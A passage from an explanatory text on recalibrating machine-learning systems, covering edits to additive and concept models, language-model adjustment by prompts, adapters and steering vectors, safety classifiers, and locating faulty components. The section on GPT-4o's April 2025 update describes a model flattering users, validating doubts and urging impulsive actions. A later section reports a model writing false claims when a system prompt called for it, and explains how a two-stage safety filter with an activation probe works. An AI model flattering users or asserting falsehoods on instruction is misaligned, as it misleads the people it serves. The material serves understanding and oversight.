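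Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the edited models led to better decisions. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and track its performance. One participant reported that smoothing small bumps and making curves rise or fall steadily had improved accuracy in deployment, but gave no figures.

### Removing a concept permanently

Editors can make a similar change to a model that recognises images through concepts. They set a concept's weight for a given answer to zero, instead of correcting the concept in a single image, so that it no longer counts towards that answer in any image.

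Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained image network into a concept bottleneck model. For each concept, such as "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. They can also get a direction from the concept's name, using a network trained on images and text. They then measure how far each new image lies along every direction and train a weighted sum of these measurements to give the answer.

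In one experiment, every training image of a table also contained a dog, so the model gave "dog" a positive weight for "table". Setting that weight to zero also lowers the total score for tables relative to other objects, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues enlarged the remaining positive weights to compensate. For example, if "dog" had a weight of 2 and two other concepts had weights of 1 each, those two would rise to 2. Across ten scenarios of this kind, only zeroing the weight raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, while zeroing it and enlarging the others raised accuracy to 75.0%.

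The researchers knew which concept to remove in that experiment. In a separate study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers had to decide for themselves what to remove in nine scenarios. In each, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and removed those they thought might hinder the model in the real world. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. They didn't see the model's accuracy until they had finished all nine scenarios.

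| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class | Uses images from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | No |
| Random removal | 60.4% | No |
| Removal chosen by people | 71.9% | No |
| Removal chosen by an automatic search | 74.0% | Yes |
| Retraining | 82.4% | Yes |

Random removal and the automatic search each removed as many concepts as the person had. The search removed one concept at a time, always the one whose removal raised accuracy most. People came close to the search's accuracy without seeing the images it used. Random removal slightly lowered accuracy, so people's choice of concepts clearly mattered. Furby and colleagues mention a later study that repeated this kind of experiment.

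The study's task was easier than it would be in practice, because every scenario contained a misleading association and participants knew which class to examine. The results therefore don't show how often people would remove useful concepts from a model without flaws. Retraining also helped about twice as much as people's edits, so an organisation that has images from the new setting should probably retrain. Removing concepts by hand is most useful before such images exist.

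### When other inputs carry the same effect

After an editor removes a term, related inputs can still produce part of its effect. Suppose the triage model also has an input for inhaler use, and training has split the asthma effect into −0.5 for asthma and −0.4 for the inhaler. If the patient with low oxygen, confusion and asthma also uses an inhaler, removing only the asthma term gives a logit of −1.4 and a risk of 0.198, so the system still sends the patient home.

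Refitting the model without the asthma input could make this worse. The inhaler's weight might absorb most of the missing effect and become −0.8, giving a risk of 0.142. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change in this way when someone removes an input and retrains the model.

It is therefore safer to keep asthma in the model during training, so that its term absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and remove the term afterwards. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends the same order for a different reason. Its method first trains the most accurate model possible, then prunes or extends it on experts' advice, even if accuracy falls. The triage editor should also look for related terms and edit them together. If the model needs refitting, the editor can require the inhaler's weight to be zero or higher.

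Checking inputs separately can miss effects that appear only when several are removed. *ReCAP* (2026) discusses a diagnostic system in which two concepts duplicate each other. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other supplies the same information, but removing both changes the diagnostic probabilities. *ReCAP* proposes removing one concept at a time and checking again before removing the next.

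Yuksekgonul and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in a hybrid version of their model, which adds a second part that uses all of the network's internal numbers to make up for missing concepts. When they removed the misleading concept and enlarged the other weights, the hybrid's accuracy rose by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the model without the second part. They suggest that the second part may still contain information about the removed concept. An editor could remove that part too, but the model would lose the accuracy it adds.

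### Choosing a value other than zero

Deleting the asthma term sets asthma's effect to zero, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if hospitals don't admit them. Wang and colleagues, who also deleted the term, call the deletion a conservative edit and a step in the right direction.

For a triage patient with only low oxygen and asthma, the original model gives a risk of 0.063, and deleting the asthma term raises it to 0.142. The system sends the patient home in both cases. But if the true effect of asthma without intensive care were +0.7, the risk would be 0.250 and the patient should be admitted.

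Data from asthmatic patients whom hospitals had sent home would be ideal for estimating this effect, but Caruana (2017) points out that collecting it would be unethical. A hospital could instead look for past patients with asthma who received ordinary care, record everyone's treatment and refit the model with treatment as a separate input. The asthmatic patients who received ordinary care may have had milder asthma, though, so the estimate could still be too low.

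Clinicians may not need an exact figure for asthma's effect. Without an asthma term, this patient's logit is about 0.41 below the threshold, so the system should admit the patient if asthma adds more than that. An increase of 0.41 raises the odds of a severe course by about half. Clinicians may be able to agree that the effect is at least that large. Until they do, the system could refer every pneumonia patient with asthma to a doctor.

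### Judging an edit on biased records

Ordinary test data can make a correct edit look like a mistake. Suppose the hospital's records include 1,000 patients with low oxygen, confusion and asthma, and 130 of them fell seriously ill despite intensive care. The original model predicts 130 such cases and the edited one predicts 269, so the Brier score for this group worsens from 0.113 to 0.132. Yet if 269 of these patients would have fallen seriously ill at home, the edited model is the right one for deciding whom to admit. More test records from the same hospital wouldn't help, because those patients would have received intensive care too.

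Test labels can also describe something slightly different from what the model is meant to predict. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) presents an additive model, designed for experts to edit, that detects overshooting tops in satellite images. These are places where a strong updraft pushes a storm cloud above its flat top. The training labels mark convection in general, so an edit that helps the model detect overshooting tops better could reduce its agreement with the labels. Experts could label a sample of images by hand, which would be slow but give a fairer test.

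But editors can't dismiss every bad score in this way, or no test could count against them. They should be able to explain how the records became misleading, as the doctors could with asthma, preferably before they see the score.

Hsiao and colleagues edited their model of where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, which is based on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. In the original model, very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and the ground had slid at just two of them. Hsiao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the model's curve for groundwater depth they considered plausible, and replaced the original with it. They also changed the curves for shaking and distance from a river, and parts of the terms that combine these inputs.

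After the edits, accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting landslides that hadn't happened. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was sometimes right for the wrong reason, because it lacked inputs such as soil type and used the available ones to compensate.

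That may well be true, but the asthmatic patients had been treated, whereas nobody had treated the ground at these sites to stop it from sliding. The test records therefore show what the model is meant to predict, and the lower score for Christchurch is probably a real loss. The way they rebuilt the combined terms may have contributed to it. They added together the new curves for two inputs, rescaled the result, and used it to replace the most implausible parts of the combined term, which partly counts the same effects twice. At one site near a river where the ground had not slid, this changed the combined term for distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2, which alone multiplied the predicted odds of sliding by about 1,000.

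The edited model could still do better in places with different soil, but the study tested it only on Christchurch sites. Data from another earthquake would provide a fairer comparison. If soil type is the missing input, adding it and refitting the model might correct the curves without redrawing them by hand.

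## Adjusting language models through prompts, adapters, internal directions and safety filters

Operators can adjust a large language model by changing the text it reads, adding a small set of weights, shifting the numbers it computes internally, or screening what goes in and comes out. The model has no curve for asthma that an editor could redraw, because its replies depend on billions of weights, hardly any of which has a meaning that people could name.

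Suppose the triage hospital also runs a language model that answers staff questions about admission. The hospital could adjust five parts of this assistant:

| Part | What the operator changes | How to undo it | What else it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions in ordinary language | Restore the old text | Any reply, because the model always reads the prompt |
| Document store | Texts that the model consults | Restore the old document | Other answers that draw on the same text |
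| Low-rank adapter | A small set of extra weights | Switch the adapter off | Any reply written with the adapter on |
| Internal direction | Numbers added inside the model | Set the strength to zero | How fluent and relevant the replies are |
| Safety classifier | The rule or threshold for blocking | Restore the old setting | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |

### Changing what the model reads

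A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The hospital might write "Always give the estimated risk as a percentage." The weights stay the same, and the model reads the instruction together with each question. If a doctor types the same sentence into one conversation, it affects only that conversation.

A new prompt takes effect as soon as the operator has distributed it, and the operator can withdraw it just as quickly. Conversations already under way still contain replies written under the old prompt, and these can influence later replies. Although the instruction is easy to read, the operator has to test it to learn its effect, whereas an editor can calculate the effect of a weight of −0.9 for asthma in advance.

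A document store lets people change the facts a model works with. When someone asks a question, a search component selects a few relevant passages, the system adds them to the question, and the model writes an answer. If the hospital lowers its admission threshold from 0.20 to 0.10, an employee can edit the stored guidance, and the assistant can give the new figure once the search component has processed the new text.

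Clinicians can read the passages the search selects, so when an answer is wrong, they can check whether the search found the wrong passage or the model misread the right one. But the search may return an old training leaflet, which still gives 0.20, instead of the new guidance. The model may also repeat something it learned in training, so deleting a document doesn't guarantee that its content will disappear from the answers.

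### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI once used a prompt change to limit a model's faulty behaviour while it prepared to replace the model. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

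OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone but had combined badly. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and others concerned memory and fresher data. Together, they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is another example of entanglement, like the Waymo release that made an unchanged feature dangerous around school buses.

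Prompting a model not to flatter doesn't remove what training put into its weights. In this case, the prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the system message used at launch had "unintended behavior effects". The message included the instruction "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI doesn't discuss this wording as a cause in its longer account, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the prompt rather than the weights.

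The account also doesn't include a measurement of flattery between the two repairs. It says only that the new prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. OpenAI didn't test for flattery in its launch process, so it probably had no ready way to check how well the new prompt worked.

Restoring the old model was slower but safer, because people had already used that version at scale. It also undid whatever the update had improved. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would address the training itself, but only in a later model.

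### Training a small addition to the weights

An operator who wants to change the model's weights without replacing the model can train a low-rank adapter, usually known as LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights, W. The adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much narrower tables:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A condenses the layer's 4,096 inputs into 8 numbers, and B turns those 8 into an adjustment to each of the 4,096 outputs.

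Training changes only A and B, using examples of the desired behaviour. The hospital might collect several hundred answers in the form it wants. This takes longer than writing a prompt but is simple to undo, because removing BA leaves exactly the original W. Full fine-tuning changes W itself, so the operator has to keep a copy of the old weights to be able to undo it.

The 8 numbers between A and B aren't labeled, so people can't read an adapter, though they can remove it. Training on answers about admission may also change how the model writes about other subjects. To limit this, the hospital could switch the adapter on only for questions about admission.

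### Adding a direction inside the model

In a language model, each layer computes a list of activations for every word or part of a word. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to them:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list, v is a direction that is supposed to represent a concept, and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

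Suppose a layer has only two activations. Formal texts average (3, 1) and informal ones (0, 5). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 2, adding αv changes an activation of (1, 2) to (2.2, 0.4), which the later layers then use as input. A negative α would make the reply less formal, and setting α to zero restores the original model. The operator needs access to the activations, which customers who only send text to a company's model don't normally have.

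The steering strength α is hard to choose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested a range of strengths and sorted the replies into understeered, successful and oversteered. In every model and with every method, the success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased. For one method, the strengths that worked on a small Llama model were less than a twentieth of those that worked on the two other models, so an operator who switches models can't reuse the old setting.

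The direction itself, v, is just as sensitive. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) calls existing steering methods "incredibly brittle". Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after the researchers made small changes to which words and layers they used to compute v.

A single direction may also be too simple for some concepts. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) use examples from both ends of a scale to estimate several directions along which a concept varies. At layers where a concept has several such directions, their method did at least as well as adding one vector and produced far fewer degenerate replies.

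### How prompts, adapters and directions compare

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested these methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They used sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the model had to answer ten unrelated instructions while working the concept into every reply.

Another language model gave each reply three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

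The table shows results averaged over the two layers tested in each model. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well a method recognises the concept in existing text.

| Method | Steering, 2B model (0 to 2) | Steering, 9B model (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit of activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
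| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe used as a direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest on average and did much better with the larger model. The researchers had the resources to test full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, where it scored 0.68. The adapters learned from only 72 examples per concept and might have done better with more. The best score is only a little over half the maximum, so none of these methods offers precise control over a reply.

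With every steering method, replies also followed the instruction less well as Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength. Prompts and adapters had no strength setting in this test, so it doesn't show how much a more forceful prompt would affect the rest of the reply.

The gap between detection and steering matters more for recalibration. The difference in means and the linear probe recognised concepts about as well as any method, but they steered poorly. Later layers don't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from an earlier one. Laguna and colleagues had the same problem with chest X-rays until they fine-tuned the later layers.

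AxBench probably understates how well some directions work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found much lower success rates for low-level concepts such as punctuation style than for broader ones.

The result for sparse autoencoders has needed the most revision. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, but nobody specifies its meaning, so someone has to label it afterwards. AxBench used labels written by a language model.

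Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On the 9-billion-parameter model, features matched to tags from several of the sites scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA adapters, but below prompting.

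The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the features were scored on simpler ones. Prompting also did better with the simpler labels, and adapters might have too. The study shows that well-chosen features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that they match adapters at the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in production than for checking whether a feature's label is right.

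### Why a direction is a weaker handle than a designed interface

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, use the difference in means to represent character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses this description to generate contrasting examples, and the vector is the difference between their average activations. Subtracting the vector is meant to suppress the trait, for instance when fine-tuning has changed a model's personality undesirably.

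Operators can also use a persona vector to monitor a model without changing it, by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector. AxBench's results support monitoring more than steering, since the difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but far from the best for steering models toward them.

Steering's effects on general ability need careful testing because a small check can miss them. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a follow-up, used vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, to make models less inclined to agree with users. Two of these vectors caused no errors on 16 factual questions, but the study did not test general ability. Even if steering caused errors on 10% of such questions, a 16-question test would find no errors nearly one time in five.

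The same study shows that a vector's name is an unreliable guide to what it does. Selected vectors for critical roles, which nobody had built to reduce flattery, reduced agreement 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose on a Gemma model, and 98% as much on a Qwen model. This helps an operator who wants less flattery, but someone who adds the "judge" vector to get a more formal tone may also get a less agreeable assistant. The study found that the family a role belongs to was only a partial guide to its effect.

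A direction depends on the examples used to compute it, and these can differ in more than the intended concept. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the ones that didn't. The difference between the averages of the two sets can therefore also reflect the two models' writing styles. If a hospital's formal examples are all longer than its informal ones, its "formality" direction may also make replies longer.

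Training can also change what a vector means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed vectors for traits such as "evil" at successive stages of a model's training. The vectors kept changing throughout training, mostly early on, and the differences corresponded to different versions of the trait. For example, sadism became a larger part of "evil" early on. After retraining a model, an operator should therefore recompute the vector and check its effect.

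The consolidation mark in the triage system has a definition, a radiologist can check it against the X-ray, and the risk model always gives it a weight of 1.5. A steering vector, by contrast, has nothing like the X-ray to check it against, and nobody designed the later layers to use it in a particular way.

### Language models with a concept layer

Developers can instead build the interface into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer of named neurons to the open model Llama3-8B. The final layer connects these neurons to words, so setting the "sport" neuron to a high value makes words about sport more likely. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies the same idea to a model that generates proteins.

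The reported effect on performance is small. The modified Llama model's accuracy at identifying concepts differed by less than 1% from that of an ordinary fine-tuned version, and its perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, was similar. The perplexity test was not the standard one, in which a model predicts a fixed body of text. Neither result measures whether the modification weakened the model's reasoning or factual knowledge.

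*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a direction for every concept during training and uses these directions to form its predictions. An operator steers it by adding a concept's direction to the activations from a chosen layer onwards. This resembles ordinary activation steering, except that nobody has to estimate the direction from examples, because the model already uses it. AxBench steered ordinary Gemma models without prompts, though not very well, so the paper goes too far in claiming that other existing models can't be steered that way.

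Some of that model's concepts have labels from training, while it learned others without labels. People still have to work out what the unlabeled concepts mean, much as they do with sparse autoencoder features. Leakage may also affect concept values in language models, as it does in image models.

Even with named concepts, it isn't always clear which values an operator should enter. Suppose a model has one group of concept values for mood and another for tense, and it was trained only on cheerful texts in the past tense and gloomy texts in the present tense. An operator wants a gloomy text in the past tense. One approach is to work backwards from the model's concept classifiers to find values they would label as gloomy and past. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that this approach can fail without warning on combinations that were absent from training. A plausible reason is that values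 can satisfy the classifiers even though the part of the model that writes the text never learned to use them together.

Testing on new concepts is therefore important. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model trained from the start to respond to steering. The paper's main test uses 100 AxBench concepts that the developers kept out of every stage of training.

### FlexOlmo and removable training data

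FlexOlmo divides a model according to who owns its training data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, start from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each word or part of a word. Developers usually train the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains one expert separately:

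1. The owner receives a public model and makes a copy of its expert.
2. The owner trains this copy and its entry in the router on private data. The public expert and the layers that all experts share stay frozen.
3. The owner hands over the trained expert and the router entry but keeps the data.
4. The developers put everyone's experts and router entries side by side. They can do this without further training.

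The frozen public expert keeps the others compatible. When Shi and colleagues trained experts without it, the experts diverged too much to merge easily. But each private expert is trained to be scored against only the public one, never against another owner's. The developers therefore subtract a small amount from every private expert's score, so that the router selects it only when it scores clearly higher than the public expert.

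If an owner withdraws, the developers delete the expert trained on that owner's data, along with its router entry. Suppose the router scores a word 2.0 for the news expert, 1.5 for the public expert and 0.4 for the code expert, and the model uses the top two. Without the news expert, it uses the public and code experts. The developers don't need to retrain the model, and no other part of it has learned from the owner's data.

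The guarantee doesn't cover copies of a data set's contents that appear in other data sets. Shi and colleagues built their public collection and seven private ones, such as news, code and Reddit posts, so that they didn't overlap. In practice, somebody may have pasted a newspaper's article into a Reddit post. Deleting the newspaper's expert would then leave whatever the Reddit expert had learned from that copy.

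Shi and colleagues report that adding the private experts improved the public model's results by a relative 41% on average across 31 tasks. That figure includes the benefit of more data and a larger model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the separation on performance. A better comparison is with a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, and FlexOlmo outperformed that model too.

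Removing an expert loses the gains it brought, and the losses would probably be largest on tasks related to the private data, where the gains were largest. People also can't read what an expert has learned, so a newspaper can withdraw its entire archive but can't correct one false statement within the expert.

### Screening requests and replies

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it breaks a rule. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system blocks the reply or takes another action, such as sending the request to another model. The operator can adjust the threshold without changing the language model. As with hospital admissions, the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

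Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a safety filter with two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activations in all conversations and forwards any that seem to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines these conversations, and both results determine whether they are blocked. The first stage uses an internal direction or something similar only for detection, the task on which such methods perform best in AxBench.

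The effect of each threshold depends on the other. If the probe sends 98% of harmful conversations to the second stage, and the second stage blocks 95% of those, the system blocks 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of harmful conversations. Making the second stage stricter could raise this to 98% at most, because it never receives the other 2%. To block more than 98%, the operator would have to lower the probe's threshold, which would give the slower second stage more conversations to process.

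### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for vetted users. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that access to Mythos was initially limited to certain American organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

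When the filter flags a cybersecurity request to Fable, most interfaces have Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answer instead. The filter triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and it reports no separate cyber results for Fable.

This arrangement lets the company serve two groups of users without training two models, and change the limits for one group without affecting the other. But the ability remains in Fable's weights, so the restriction depends on how well the filter works. By contrast, when OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it stopped using the faulty weights, so it didn't need a filter to catch their flattery.

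The filter also affects people with harmless requests, so a programmer fixing a security flaw may get an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities. It expects fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

Anthropic's tests also give figures for the system prompt. The company measured how Fable responded to single requests in seven languages, with the extra filters switched off:

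| Measure | No system prompt | Prompt used on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Benign requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

If 1% of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause about 337 needless refusals. The prompt would be worthwhile if a harmful reply is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal, which seems likely for most of the subjects tested.

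A model that follows prompts closely can also follow bad instructions. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to write claims that contradicted its earlier answers when the system prompt called for it, such as that the moon landing was faked. An organisation that adjusts a model through its prompt therefore needs to control who can edit the prompt.

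Passing a request to another model replaces the whole system for part of a conversation, which has side effects. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations with the filters and replacement models in place and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures. The replacement could be less aligned with Anthropic's aims than Fable, though it was also less able to give dangerous help.

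## Finding the faulty component and testing a repair

When a chatbot flatters its users or a self-driving car drives past a school bus that is picking up children, engineers have to work out which component to change. They can rarely tell from the wrong output alone, because an error in one component can pass through the others unchanged, disappear or become more serious. Correcting the error can also make the final output worse.

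### How errors travel between components

In the earlier triage example, the reader missed the consolidation in a patient with low oxygen. Without a correction, the system calculates a risk of 0.142 instead of 0.426 and sends the patient home, even though the risk model and the admission rule correctly processed the marks they received.

Suppose the reader also marks confusion, which this patient doesn't have. The sum is −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1.0, the risk is 0.269, and the system admits the patient. The decision is right because the two errors partly cancel. A clinician who notices only the false confusion mark and removes it brings the risk back to 0.142, and the system sends home someone who needs to be admitted.

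A later component can also amplify a small error. Risks of 0.198 and 0.202 are practically the same, but the admission rule sends a patient with the first risk home and keeps a patient with the second in hospital overnight.

Sometimes several components contribute to an error. In the caption that mentioned a non-existent blender, the detector had given "blender" a fairly low score. The language model then built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues argue that nobody can separate the three contributions by examining the system as it stands.

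### Trying out a repair by hand

Their solution is to have people imitate a repair before anyone builds it:

1. Crowdworkers rate the captions that the system currently produces.
2. Workers correct the output of one component, for example by deleting objects from the detector's list that aren't in the picture.
3. The rest of the system runs again with the corrected output.
4. Workers rate the new captions.

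The researchers test repairs to several components together by repeating the second and third steps for each component in turn. Workers therefore judge the language model's sentences only after the model has received the corrected word list.

Nushi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most workers rated it at least 4 out of 5.

| Component corrected | What workers did | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
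|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | Added and removed objects and activities | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | Removed implausible or clumsy captions | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | Chose the best of the top ten captions | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | All of the above | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250, so the most expensive test came to $1,850. Months of engineering on the wrong component would cost far more. In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had assumed. Nearly half the money went on the language model, where corrections helped least because most captions with clumsy language had other problems too.

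The reranker can only choose among the captions it receives. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found nothing suitable in the top ten captions, so even a perfect reranker would have failed. Correcting all three components produced more satisfactory captions than a perfect reranker alone could have, probably because correcting the earlier components gave the reranker good captions it had lacked.

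Correcting a component can also make the system's output worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's list wrongly included "computer". Workers accurately reduced the list to the prominent things in the picture. But the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it generated a caption about a person instead, which was worse than the original caption.

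The averages show the same weakness. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, slightly higher than correcting both objects and activities did. Correcting only the activities left it at 57.1%, no better than before. Given a correct activity, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". A better detector would therefore need to be paired with a better language model.

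These figures show how much a nearly perfect component would help, which engineers may not be able to build. The comparison probably also favours the reranker, because one group of people chose the captions and another rated them, whereas a real reranker would have to learn what people prefer. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the workers' corrections to imitate a more realistic repair.

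### When one change compensates for another fault

People often adjust the component they can change instead of the one that is broken. Suppose the triage reader regularly misses consolidation. Clinicians notice that patients with a score of 0.142 keep returning seriously ill, so the hospital lowers the admission threshold from 0.20 to 0.14. Months later, the supplier repairs the reader.

In this example, the faulty reader marks 1,500 patients as having only low oxygen. The marks are right for 1,000 of them, and their risk is 0.142. The other 500 also have consolidation, and their risk is 0.426. As before, a missed severe case counts as a loss of 4 and a needless admission as a loss of 1.

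| Reader | Threshold | Severe cases sent home | Needless admissions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.20 | 355 | 0 | 1,420 |
| Faulty | 0.14 | 0 | 1,145 | 1,145 |
| Repaired | 0.14 | 0 | 1,145 | 1,145 |
| Repaired | 0.20 | 142 | 287 | 855 |

Lowering the threshold was a reasonable response while the reader was faulty. After the repair, the 500 patients with consolidation have a score of 0.426, and the system would admit them at either threshold. Among the patients in the table, the lower threshold now adds only the 1,000 with low oxygen alone, whose risk is too low to justify admission given how the hospital weighs the errors. Outside the table, it also admits patients whose only finding is consolidation and whose risk is 0.182.

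The middle rows show why such a situation can last. Repairing the reader alone changes none of these decisions, so a hospital that tested only that repair might conclude that it was useless. Restoring the threshold alone would make things worse. Only the two changes together reduce the loss, so someone who tests them one at a time will never see the reduction.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) state the general problem as the principle that changing anything changes everything. A learned model mixes its inputs, so if the distribution of one input changes and engineers retrain the model, the weights of all the other inputs may shift.

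The principle is too strong for a system like this one if taken literally. Repairing the reader leaves asthma's weight at −0.9 and makes no difference to patients whose marks were already right, but it changes the effect of the 0.14 threshold even though nobody has changed the threshold itself. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way. Before repairing a component, engineers should at least check everything that uses its output and every setting people chose while the fault was present.

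### Letting users say which component failed

People can sometimes identify the faulty component without knowing how the system works. *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) studied a software agent that follows typed commands, such as "build a box", in a virtual world made of blocks. One learned component translates each command into a small program, and another finds the objects the command mentions. Hand-written code does most of the rest.

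After each command, a crowdworker answered simple questions about whether the agent had done the task, understood the command and recognised the right objects. Commands that workers flagged as misunderstood went to other workers, who built the correct program by answering one to three questions at a time. Missed objects went to a separate labelling tool. Software then retrained the components and put the new versions into use.

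This loop ran for 22 rounds and included the vision component from the eleventh. Engineers had built the agent and designed the questions, but they didn't have to identify the faulty component or label the data. Improving the design with clearer instructions, compulsory answers, a more familiar layout and bonus payments reduced the cost of collecting one language error by 71%.

When workers blamed the language component, they were right 89% of the time, but they caught only about 43% of its known errors. This may be partly because a wrong program can still produce the right action by chance, leaving workers with no reason to complain.

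Both components got better at handling the new commands, but it is less clear how much the workers' blame contributed. Training the language component only on reported errors had caused unwanted feedback effects, so Sun and colleagues switched to using all the commands, including those it had understood. The retrained components also did worse than the originals on the original test data. Further training on the old data brought them almost back to their earlier level but reduced the improvement on the new commands.

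### Finding the decisive mistake in a team of language models

Many recent systems consist of several language models that work together. One model, the orchestrator, plans the task and instructs the others, usually called agents, which browse the web, read files or write code. The models communicate in ordinary language, so people can read every message that passes between them. But a single task can produce more than a hundred messages, and reading them all takes time.

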